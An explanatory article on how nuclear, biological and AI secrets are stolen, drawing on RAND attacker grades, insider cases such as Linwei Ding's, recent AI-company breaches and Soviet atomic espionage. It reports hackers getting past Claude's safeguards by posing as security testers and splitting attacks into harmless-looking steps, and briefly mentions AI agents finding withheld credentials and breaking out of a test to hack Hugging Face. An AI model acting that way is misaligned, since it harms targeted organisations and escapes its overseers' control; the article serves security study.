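# Theft of nuclear, biological and AI secrets: how it happens, how it is prevented, and how it could drive arms races

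## What the secrets are and why their theft could matter

The theft of nuclear, biological and AI secrets is the unauthorised taking of information that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or run a very powerful AI system. Spies stole such secrets from the wartime project that produced the first atomic bombs, and AI companies became targets much later. Information security is the work of protecting information, and the systems that hold it, from unauthorised access, disclosure, alteration or destruction. It covers more than theft, since an intruder who wipes a laboratory's records has breached its security even if they learn nothing useful. Theft matters because a few organisations hold secrets that others could use to do enormous harm.

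### Three holders and their secrets

A nuclear weapons agency has warhead designs, which consist of the drawings, dimensions, materials and test results that specify how the parts fit together and what they do during detonation. A foreign government with a good design could skip some of the calculations and tests that went into it, but it would still have to make or obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

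A biological laboratory may have unpublished data on a dangerous pathogen, such as results showing which genetic changes help a virus to spread. *80,000 Hours career review* (Bloomfield, 2023), a guide to security jobs from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of genetic sequences that someone could use to engineer a pandemic. Defensive work produces secrets too. A scientist who studies countermeasures against pathogens may record weaknesses in existing defences so that they can be fixed, but an attacker could use the same notes to exploit those weaknesses. *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (Zabel and Muehlhauser, 2019; "GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk) raised this problem and added that such worries were already hampering research on biological risks.

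At an AI company the most obvious target for theft is a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whereas a thief needs only to copy files. A company can withhold a model it considers dangerous, but this works only as long as nobody copies the weights. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic held back its new model Mythos because, it said, the model had found exploitable flaws in every major operating system and web browser. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* (2026) describes what followed. Anthropic gave a small number of partners access so that they could repair their software, and the team behind the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in its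 first month with Mythos than in the whole previous year. A public version came out eight weeks later, and within days the US government forced the company to disable it. People, including Anthropic, still dispute how dangerous that version was.

Stolen weights also come without much of the protection that surrounds a model in normal use. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch dangerous answers. A customer seeking dangerous answers through the company's own service has to get past these safeguards, but someone who has the weights can leave out the filters and retrain the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing.

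Besides weights, AI companies' secrets include algorithmic insights, which are techniques or design know-how that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to build. A thief who steals weights gets one model, which will become outdated, but a thief who steals an insight can use it in every model they build afterwards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, gives the example of a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing thousands of pages of the company's AI secrets. They covered hardware that Google had designed for itself and the software it used to train advanced models.

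The discoveries AI models make are a still newer kind of secret. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that leading AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* points out that it is unclear how serious the weaknesses are, and US agencies said in a joint statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Still, a working method for breaking encryption would be valuable to any intelligence service, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that such discoveries may be vulnerable to theft.

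Some of what these organisations know is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and that documents do not convey. Examples include recognising when a laboratory culture is about to fail and knowing which of forty settings matters in a long training run. A thief who copies a whole archive may still lack this knowledge.

### How stolen information differs from stolen material

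A stocktake can reveal that plutonium has been stolen, and if the police recover the metal, the thief no longer has it. When someone copies a secret file, the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. The thief can easily make more copies and pass them on, so investigators who recover one copy still can't be sure that no others exist.

The theft of John Podesta's emails is a well-known example. In March 2016 Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a forged security warning about his email account. An aide recognised the forgery and meant to call it "illegitimate", but by his own account mistyped the word as "legitimate". Someone then clicked the link in the message, and Russian intelligence hackers gained access to some 60,000 emails. Podesta still had all the emails, but he had lost control over who else could read them. The public learned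 of the theft in the last weeks of the campaign, when the hackers leaked the emails.

The closest evidence on the theft of AI models comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already stored the files keeps them. Bengio and colleagues therefore describe releasing weights as irreversible. They expect stolen weights to pose similar risks, possibly without any of the mitigations that a careful developer adds before publication.

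They also knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. A stolen model in open circulation would probably attract notice, so the lack of known cases is some evidence that none is circulating. It is weaker evidence that no state has secretly copied a model, because the victim might not know about the theft or might not disclose it.

The harm can also come long after the theft. Intelligence services collect encrypted data that they cannot yet read and store it until they can, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The National Security Agency says that adversaries are already doing this. So an organisation may assume a theft is harmless because the files were encrypted, only for the thief to read them ten years later. An organisation that discovers a theft can change a stolen password within minutes, but it cannot change the genetic sequence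 of a virus. Replacing a warhead design or a leading AI model takes a great deal of time and money, and the thief still has the copy.

Stolen information is in one respect less dangerous than stolen material. A stolen design is useful only to people with the materials, equipment and skill to build from it, whereas a stolen warhead is already a weapon, even if its locks may prevent the thief from using it. Model weights fall somewhere in between, since they are a finished product that needs only suitable computers to run.

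### The claim that theft feeds arms races

80,000 Hours has argued that information security is unusually important work because criminals or aggressive states might attack organisations with sensitive data on biological threats, nuclear weapons or advanced AI. Bloomfield wrote that such attacks could "contribute to dangerous competitive dynamics (such as arms races) or directly lead to catastrophe".

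An arms race is a contest in which rivals build up their weapons, or other capabilities that matter for power, in response to each other. It can start even if nobody wants war. In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes to make itself safer make its rivals feel less safe, and they respond in kind. For example, a government that speeds up its weapons programme only because it fears falling behind gives its neighbour a reason to do the same.

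Theft could make an AI race worse by shrinking the leader's lead. Suppose an AI company is a year ahead of its nearest rival. It can spend three months testing a new model for dangerous behaviour and still release it first. If the rival steals the model, most of that lead disappears, and taking three months to test may now mean losing first place. The company, or the government behind it, then has a reason to hurry, and so does the rival, which has just caught up and wants to stay level.

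Zabel and Muehlhauser made the AI part of this case in 2019, when both worked on catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. They were concerned with future systems that could transform society or match people at most mental work. They argued that without highly skilled defenders, theft would probably make malicious or incautious people more likely to be the first to use such a system. They also thought theft would worsen races between AI projects, leading developers to deploy hastily and leave too little time for safety research and testing. They called this a common view among people who had studied the question for several years, but acknowledged much disagreement about the details and which risks were larger.

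Rivalry played little part in their argument about biology. They worried that stolen information would help terrorists, or states that wanted to start or expand a biological weapons programme. They had the impression that many biosecurity specialists in the national security community believed some states already had one. They feared that cheaper and more sophisticated methods of engineering organisms would make such programmes more attractive, and they thought states were the most likely source of sophisticated cyberattacks. Someone who publishes a stolen virus recipe, or releases a virus made from it, can cause a catastrophe whether or not any government reacts to the theft.

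Both articles were written to interest readers in security careers, not to test the claim. They argue from plausible mechanisms and cite no cases in which a theft demonstrably set off or sped up a race. *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths*, an April 2023 post from 80,000 Hours, says only that poor security could plausibly contribute to unhealthy race dynamics. The post is more definite about misuse, saying that even if the developers of advanced AI or biotechnology are careful, theft can put their inventions into the hands of far more reckless people.

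In one scenario from the organisation's 2026 review of AI security, a major power sets off a global arms race by training a model in secret, without any theft. In another, the United States and China keep racing because neither can trust the other to stop. A treaty to slow down would require each side to check what the other was building and running, and 80,000 Hours argues that this is very difficult unless both can secure their AI systems and let others verify them. Weak security could therefore prolong a race by making an agreement harder to reach, even if nobody stole a model. But if mistrust alone can keep a race going, a race that follows a theft may have had other causes.

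### Four links, each of which can fail

The claim becomes easier to test as a chain of four separate claims:

1. An attacker can take the secret.
2. The thief can use it.
3. Rivals change their behaviour because of the theft, or the thief does harm directly.
4. The outcome is worse than it would have been without the theft.

All four links have to hold. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempted theft succeeds with probability 0.8 and that each of the three later links then has a probability of 0.5. The probability of the whole chain is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.1. One chance in ten would be alarming where the possible harm is a pandemic or a nuclear war, but it is much lower than the 0.8 that someone might assume from looking only at how easily attackers get in.

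Recent reports suggest that leading AI companies are vulnerable to theft, though whether anyone has stolen their secrets is a separate question. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below the third of five security levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which rates protection against increasingly capable attackers. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Anthropic conceded in an August risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced techniques, according to Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

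A thief may still lack what is needed to use a stolen secret. A bomb design is of little use without fissile material, and pathogen data may be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. In AI, the thief may lack chips. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's AI chips to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), but that Huawei could give him only 16,000. His remarks leaked in July 2026 and appear in *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Stolen training methods would not have made up that shortage. Stolen weights would have helped more, because a thief who has them can skip the training and needs chips only to run the model.

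Rivals respond to what they believe has happened. The same issue of the newsletter describes how senior US officials reacted to Kimi K3, a strong new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They accused Chinese companies of "stealing" through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers so that it gains some of the other's abilities, and the administration was reportedly considering sanctions. Transformer pointed out that nobody outside Moonshot knew how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity. An accusation of theft can evidently lead governments to consider retaliation before anyone has established how much the theft helped. Imposing sanctions is different from racing, though, and a victim might equally respond by tightening its security. Spying can even ease a race, because a developer that learns from stolen documents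 that its competitor is far behind has less reason to cut corners on safety.

The hardest part to settle is what would have happened without the theft, because nobody can observe it. The rival might have made the same discovery a little later, bought it, or read it in a journal. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If so, a thief who stole a leading model would often have it only months before a comparable model was free to download. Those months can matter a great deal if the owner was using them to repair software that the model could attack, as Anthropic's partners were doing with Mythos, and much less if nobody was using them. The effect of the Podesta emails is also hard to judge, even though the theft, the thief and the leak are all well documented. Bloomfield says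 only that it is possible that the controversy played a non-trivial role in Clinton's defeat.

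## Who tries to steal the secrets and how they get out

Whether a theft succeeds depends a great deal on who attempts it. An intelligence agency can spend a million times as much as a hobbyist to steal the same file. RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights sorts attacks into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. The figures for each category are rough upper limits.

| Grade | People and skill | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
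|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional knowledge of information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; better hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional with their own hacking infrastructure | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals with major infrastructure, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees |
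| OC4 | 100 people experienced in hacking, recruiting informants, physical operations and other trades, with state support | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, and state infrastructure built up over decades | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

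The grades describe operations rather than the people or countries behind them, so the same group can appear in more than one grade. A criminal gang works at a low grade when it tries thousands of targets at random, and reaches OC3 only when it spends months on one company. RAND estimated that the most capable countries could run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only a handful of their highest priorities.

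Insiders are hard to place on the scale because a single employee has much less money and hacking skill than a criminal syndicate, but already has the access the syndicate must work for. RAND put both in OC3 because it judged that defending robustly against either takes a similar investment, although some of the measures differ.

### What the attackers want

States want to build what a rival has, or at least learn how far it has got. US officials have long accused China of stealing technology to catch up with the United States. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, told Congress in 2023 that Chinese hackers outnumbered the bureau's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1, according to The Cipher Brief. He was addressing a committee that decides the bureau's funding, so he had a reason to stress the size of the threat.

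A company that steals a rival's design saves the time and money the rival spent on failed versions. US prosecutors have accused three former Apple engineers of taking secrets from the company's self-driving car project to jobs with Chinese companies (Bloomberg, *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With AI Tech Theft for Chinese Firms*, 2024). Not all such cases end in conviction. In February 2024, a US court acquitted a Chinese chipmaker of all charges after prosecutors had pursued it for five years.

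Criminals mostly want money. They can demand a ransom for a secret or sell it to a buyer who understands it, even if they don't. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a thief without the computers or engineers to exploit a stolen technique could still sell it to someone who has them. A state could therefore obtain a secret without having tried to steal it.

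Insiders may want money, a better job, revenge on an employer or an advantage for their country, and some leak secrets by mistake. Even investigators may not know an insider's motive. For example, prosecutors wrote that an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

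### Why ordinary defences fail against a state

Most organisations protect themselves against attackers looking for an easy profit, who use well-known methods and can move on to another company if one resists. A state that wants a particular AI model or warhead design may have no other target, so it keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

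Standard defences also work best against methods the defender knows about. A company that promptly installs every software update is protected against flaws that have been repaired, but it remains open to attack through zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker and the wider security community have not yet discovered or dealt with. Some criminals have zero-days too, but RAND listed direct access to large numbers of them as a separate route of attack. The experts it consulted disagreed widely about how feasible that is.

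States build hacking tools in advance and use them many times, so attacking one more target costs them far less than the full price of a tool. RAND made this point in objecting to how some defenders estimate their safety from the price of an attack. For example, if a way of taking over the Chrome browser costs $500,000, a company may conclude that nobody will spend that much to attack it.

A state can also steal secrets without attacking the computers directly. An OC4 team includes people who recruit informants and people who enter buildings, and it may be able to intercept communications networks. The state protects its team from prosecution at home. The victim's background checks may screen out convicted thieves, but they will not reveal that a foreign government has threatened an honest employee's relatives. Defence is even harder for a company if the attacker is its own country's intelligence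 service, because that service can use the power of the state against the company where it operates.

Even organisations that spend heavily on security have suffered serious breaches. RAND's examples include US intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and the Iranian nuclear programme. The best-known attack on the Iranian programme was sabotage rather than theft, but it got malicious software into a guarded enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. Poor states can afford such operations too. RAND cited an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, which would pay for 40 to 80 operations at the maximum OC4 budget.

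RAND's security levels correspond to its grades of attacker, called operational capacities (OC), so a company at level 3 should stop most attackers up to OC3 but cannot count on stopping an OC4 operation. If the Financial Times was right to place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, both were exposed to OC4 attacks, which the leading states can mount many times a year. But RAND's experts agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about lower-grade attackers, because states hide their best methods.

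### RAND's catalogue of routes

RAND listed 38 routes, in nine categories, by which an attacker could reach model weights. It drew on published cases and on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these routes against real systems, though not necessarily against AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later used the same categories to list 44 routes to algorithmic insights.

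| Category | Routes to weights | Routes to insights | An example in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | Exploiting a flaw in software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 | Tricking someone into giving away a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | 2 | Finding a weakness in the login system itself |
| Bypassing access control | 3 | 2 | Finding a forgotten copy with weaker protection |
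| AI-specific routes | 5 | 5 | Getting a model to run harmful code |
| Access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | Tapping a line or watching a screen |
| Physical access to systems | 7 | 9 | Taking a laptop from an employee's home |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Breaking into a supplier that holds a copy |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | Bribing an employee |

The two reports divide some routes differently, so small changes in the counts mean little. The increase from 3 to 9 for data and networks matters more, because most of the added routes involve watching or listening. An algorithmic insight may fit into a few sentences of conversation, unlike a frontier model's weights, which can take up terabytes. Participants in a workshop for the second report said that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat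 at a party.

The twenty specialists who contributed to that workshop in May 2025 rated human intelligence as highly feasible for attackers of every grade, from OC1 to OC5. The term covers bribery, blackmail, seduction, planted job applicants and getting people to talk. They also thought that any attacker could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees, because these routes depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Russian hackers used such a route when they got John Podesta's emails with a forged security warning.

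These ratings are the judgement of a small group, not a count of incidents. They also followed the method of the 2024 report, which assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic protection. Routes that are easy against such a company may be much harder against one with good security. Still, the 32 experts interviewed for the earlier report also tended to agree that insiders were a significant risk, even though weights are far harder for a person to carry away than ideas.

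### Insiders who copy files

Klaus Fuchs and A. Q. Khan, two of the best-known nuclear thieves, already worked with the secrets they took. So did Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, whose case is unusually well documented.

Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Reports differ on how much he took because the prosecution's figures changed. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* gives more than 500 files in the original account, more than 1,000 in a later indictment and more than 2,000 pages at the trial.

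Within weeks of the first upload, a young Chinese company called Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, The Cipher Brief reports. He later founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. One of its documents mentioned his experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither company, and an intern scanned Ding's badge while he was in China to make it look as if he was at the office. Google detected unauthorised uploads in December 2023, 19 months after the first one.

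In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August but let the trade-secret convictions stand. He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release, a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement.

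So the courts have established that Ding stole the files, but not that he did so for China. Bloomberg noted in 2024 that the original charges did not allege that he had given the stolen data to either company. The US government nevertheless imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him in October 2026, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding was by then appealing against his conviction.

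The damage one insider can do depends partly on how much they can see. A Reuters investigation published in The Indian Express in November 2026 described long-standing worries about employee access at OpenAI. Five people familiar with the company's practices said it kept most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access could study sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights.

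### Recruited and planted employees

Ding apparently began copying files before he had a job offer from China. In other cases an outsider chooses an employee with useful access and persuades, pays or pressures them to hand over information. In 2022 a US jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to identify anonymous critics on the platform. Prosecutors accused a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, of helping the same officials, but he left the country before they could charge him. The Twitter case involved information about users, not technical secrets, but a foreign government could approach an engineer at an AI company in the same way.

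An attacker can also get someone hired by the target. In July 2024 the security company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean for a software job after he used a stolen American identity and an altered photograph. He passed four video interviews and a background check. The company caught him when the laptop it had sent him began loading malware, and it said he had obtained no data.

Recruitment is hard to spot because its early stages can look like an ordinary career conversation. A foreign official who tells an engineer that his home country needs him may be offering a job, asking for secrets, or both. A company that treats every such contact as espionage will accuse innocent people, and most of the suspicion would fall on immigrants.

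### Break-ins through the network

Someone without access can try to break in. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about GPT-4, its leading model at the time. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only channels open to the whole company. But because engineers discuss their work in messages, an attacker can learn about a model without breaking into the systems that hold its weights.

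Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, had written a memo that year warning that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He titled it "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after the break-in. No public evidence links China to the break-in.

In July 2025, attackers broke into the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the country's nuclear warheads, by exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft had issued a fix for related flaws earlier that month, but it was incomplete and the attackers found a way round it. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China and said two of them worked for the state, which China denied.

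The Department of Energy, which includes the agency, said the attack affected a very small number of its systems. Nobody has publicly shown that the intruders took classified information. The United States keeps warhead designs on classified networks separate from the internet, so an intruder in an agency's office software may still be unable to reach its most dangerous secrets. AI companies find it harder to isolate their leading models this way, because they have to run them on computers that serve millions of customers online.

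### Compromised suppliers

Thieves can also reach an organisation's secrets through the companies that store its data, write its software or supply its equipment. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, was hacked twice in October 2026. In the first breach, hackers used the company's internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. They reached payment information and, in some cases, confidential datasets and partly built AI models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relayed a Bloomberg report.

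The second breach exposed tens of thousands of files through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' servers. A Fireworks customer could have protected its own offices perfectly and still lost data because of a weakness at its supplier's supplier. Nobody has publicly identified who carried out the second attack.

Later that month a security start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic's systems and reached message channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic gave a milder description, saying the data included some business contact details and basic records of user accounts. The newsletter thezvi, apparently referring to the same incident, wrote that friendly testers had got into Anthropic's messaging system through flaws in third-party products. Neither account says the testers reached model weights.

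Attackers can also get in through software components that anyone can download. AI developers build on thousands of them, and an attacker who slips malicious code into a popular one can reach many companies at once. The specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated such attacks feasible even for amateurs. They thought tampering with hardware was much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, because it usually requires physical access to the equipment or a relationship with its manufacturer.

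### Hidden recorders and careless talk

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recording device behind a television in a San Francisco conference room. The company's leaders used the room for meetings and for briefings with government officials. Someone had wrapped the device in toilet paper and plugged it into the television. The model sells for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

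Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and he has pleaded not guilty. They allege that he was not authorized to enter the room and that a camera filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October, after security staff had removed the recorder. They also say that a chatbot account associated with his wife contained questions about building and hiding such a device. Prosecutors acknowledge in the complaint that no camera filmed anyone installing the recorder.

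OpenAI recovered no files from the recorder's memory card. But in November a prosecutor told the court that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, that dozens of them captured meetings at OpenAI, and that he had trade-secret material on his computer. A week earlier, the prosecution had said it was "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. An engineer can have trade secrets on his computer for legitimate reasons, so their presence does not prove theft.

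The possible Saudi connection also remains unproven. Prosecutors say a member of the royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. But according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, the complaint did not establish that any recording had reached a foreign government or that the Saudi government had directed him. OpenAI said it had no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. A judge released him on bail in November, and prosecutors then asked for him to be returned to custody, with a hearing due on 3 December, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

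A thief may simply overhear employees discussing secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues heard repeated concern about casual conversations, conference talks and social events. Researchers also work in homes, on trains and in shared offices, where a stranger may be able to read their screens. Secrecy is harder still for AI companies because their field grew out of universities, where people earn recognition by explaining their methods.

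People can also disclose secrets carelessly in writing. In 2023 Samsung restricted its employees' use of ChatGPT and similar tools after some pasted sensitive company code into the chatbot. The company worried that it could not retrieve or delete code stored on outside servers.

### How AI makes attacks cheaper

RAND's grades depend heavily on how many skilled people an attacker can employ and for how long. AI can now do some of those people's work. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to hackers sponsored by the Chinese state. The Cipher Brief reports that the hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the operation.

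The hackers got past the model's safeguards by presenting their requests as routine security tests and dividing the attack into steps that looked harmless. Claude then explored the targets' networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, collected login details and copied out data with little human supervision. That account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its models are capable and that it catches misuse. The company also reported that Claude sometimes gave the attackers login details that did not work, which slowed them because they had to check its results.

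In July 2026 three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into ChatGPT accounts belonging to several OpenAI employees. From there they reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, including its shared code repository. They reported what they had found, and OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps against similar attacks. The case suggests that a very small team can now get far into a leading AI company's systems, but all three researchers were professionals, so it gives little evidence of what an amateur could do with the same model.

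AI also helps a thief after the break-in. The size and complexity of OpenAI's shared repository may once have discouraged intruders, but AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) can search through that much material. AI can also transcribe recordings that would take a long time to listen to. Prosecutors say Alfozan had AI-generated transcripts of some of his recordings, sorted by date and content.

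Cheaper labour could therefore let some attackers operate a grade or so higher than their budgets would once have allowed. They would still lack some of a state's powers, since a criminal with a good AI model cannot tap a country's telephone network or protect an agent from arrest. Defenders use AI too. Firefox's developers used Mythos, and OpenAI said it had used its own AI product to identify the employee behind the recorder.

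Companies that give AI agents wide access to their systems also take on a new kind of insider risk. Anthropic's safety report on Mythos described early versions of the model finding login details that the company had deliberately withheld from them. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. An agent can also leak secrets without breaking any rules. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may show an employee work they are not allowed to see.

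### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report* reported no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none of the 2026 cases described above changes that. OpenAI found no sign that Alfozan had taken weights, and neither Hacktron nor Cathedral is known to have reached any. The Fireworks case comes closest, because the first intruders reached customers' partly built models, but no public report identifies any of these as a frontier model.

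Leading models have also leaked through people whom the developers had allowed to use them. RAND counted one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after the company had shared them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks became known because the files appeared in public.

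A theft by a state could stay hidden for much longer. RAND noted that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore evidence mainly against theft by criminals, who would probably try to sell the model or demand a ransom.

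## What stolen nuclear secrets changed

The effects of theft are easier to study for nuclear weapons than for AI models, because several nuclear thefts are undisputed and the thieves have had decades to use what they took. In the Soviet case, historians can read the translated documents that Soviet scientists used and the scientists' reports on them.

### What the spies gave Moscow

Soviet physicists were studying chain reactions, in which each splitting atom sets off others, before any spy reported on a bomb. Two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated in an unpublished paper that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of explosive material. They built on work that Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, had published openly in 1940. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), gave this account in the Atomic Heritage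 Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). He stressed that the Soviet Union already had people who could use what its spies later sent.

The first important theft came in the autumn of 1941. A British government committee had concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb, and that making it would take roughly two to three years. John Cairncross, a British civil servant, passed the committee's report to Soviet intelligence, but the Soviet government did not act on it. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project only in September 1942, after separate reports about German work. He put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge. Kurchatov read the British report that autumn and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought.

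Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, supplied the most valuable secrets. Peierls hired him for the British bomb project in 1941, according to the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*. Fuchs later moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American bombs, and from there he told Moscow about a problem with plutonium. Some plutonium atoms split on their own, so a simple design that fires one piece into another would start the reaction too early and fizzle. The Americans therefore used implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to test, so they could not yet have discovered the problem themselves.

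In June 1945, a month before the first American test, Fuchs handed over a detailed description of the implosion bomb and a sketch with measurements, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), by the sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi. In September he reported how fast the United States was producing uranium-235 and plutonium. Beria received a detailed plan of the bomb in October, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*.

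Like Fuchs, the physicist Theodore Hall spied at Los Alamos. He believed that sharing the bomb would keep the peace, and he passed on the implosion secret at the age of 19, according to *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, an article on the company blog of MiGFlug. Because the two men reported separately, Moscow could compare their reports to check for errors or deception. The historian Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that the laboratory's security staff tapped telephones and read mail but caught no spies there.

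### How Soviet scientists used the secrets

Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues that he was reading stolen documents. He suggested ideas in meetings and proposed promising lines of research, and his colleagues investigated them independently, according to an account of Holloway's book by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Many of them assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. Khariton, the chief bomb designer, saw some of the intelligence, but others learned only decades later that what they knew as Kurchatov's famous intuition had often been information from spies.

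This arrangement protected the spies and gave the scientists a check on the documents, but it also meant repeating a lot of work, because engineers who did not know where a number came from could not trust it without checking. Beria did not trust his own scientists much either. When they showed him a piece of plutonium, he asked how he could know what it was.

Spies had told Stalin a great deal about the American bomb project, but he ordered an all-out effort only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and the whole world saw what the bomb could do. Holloway estimates that the entire Soviet project employed at most about 1,000 people in early 1945, and in May Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more at the main laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's first priority, and he told Kurchatov to spare no expense.

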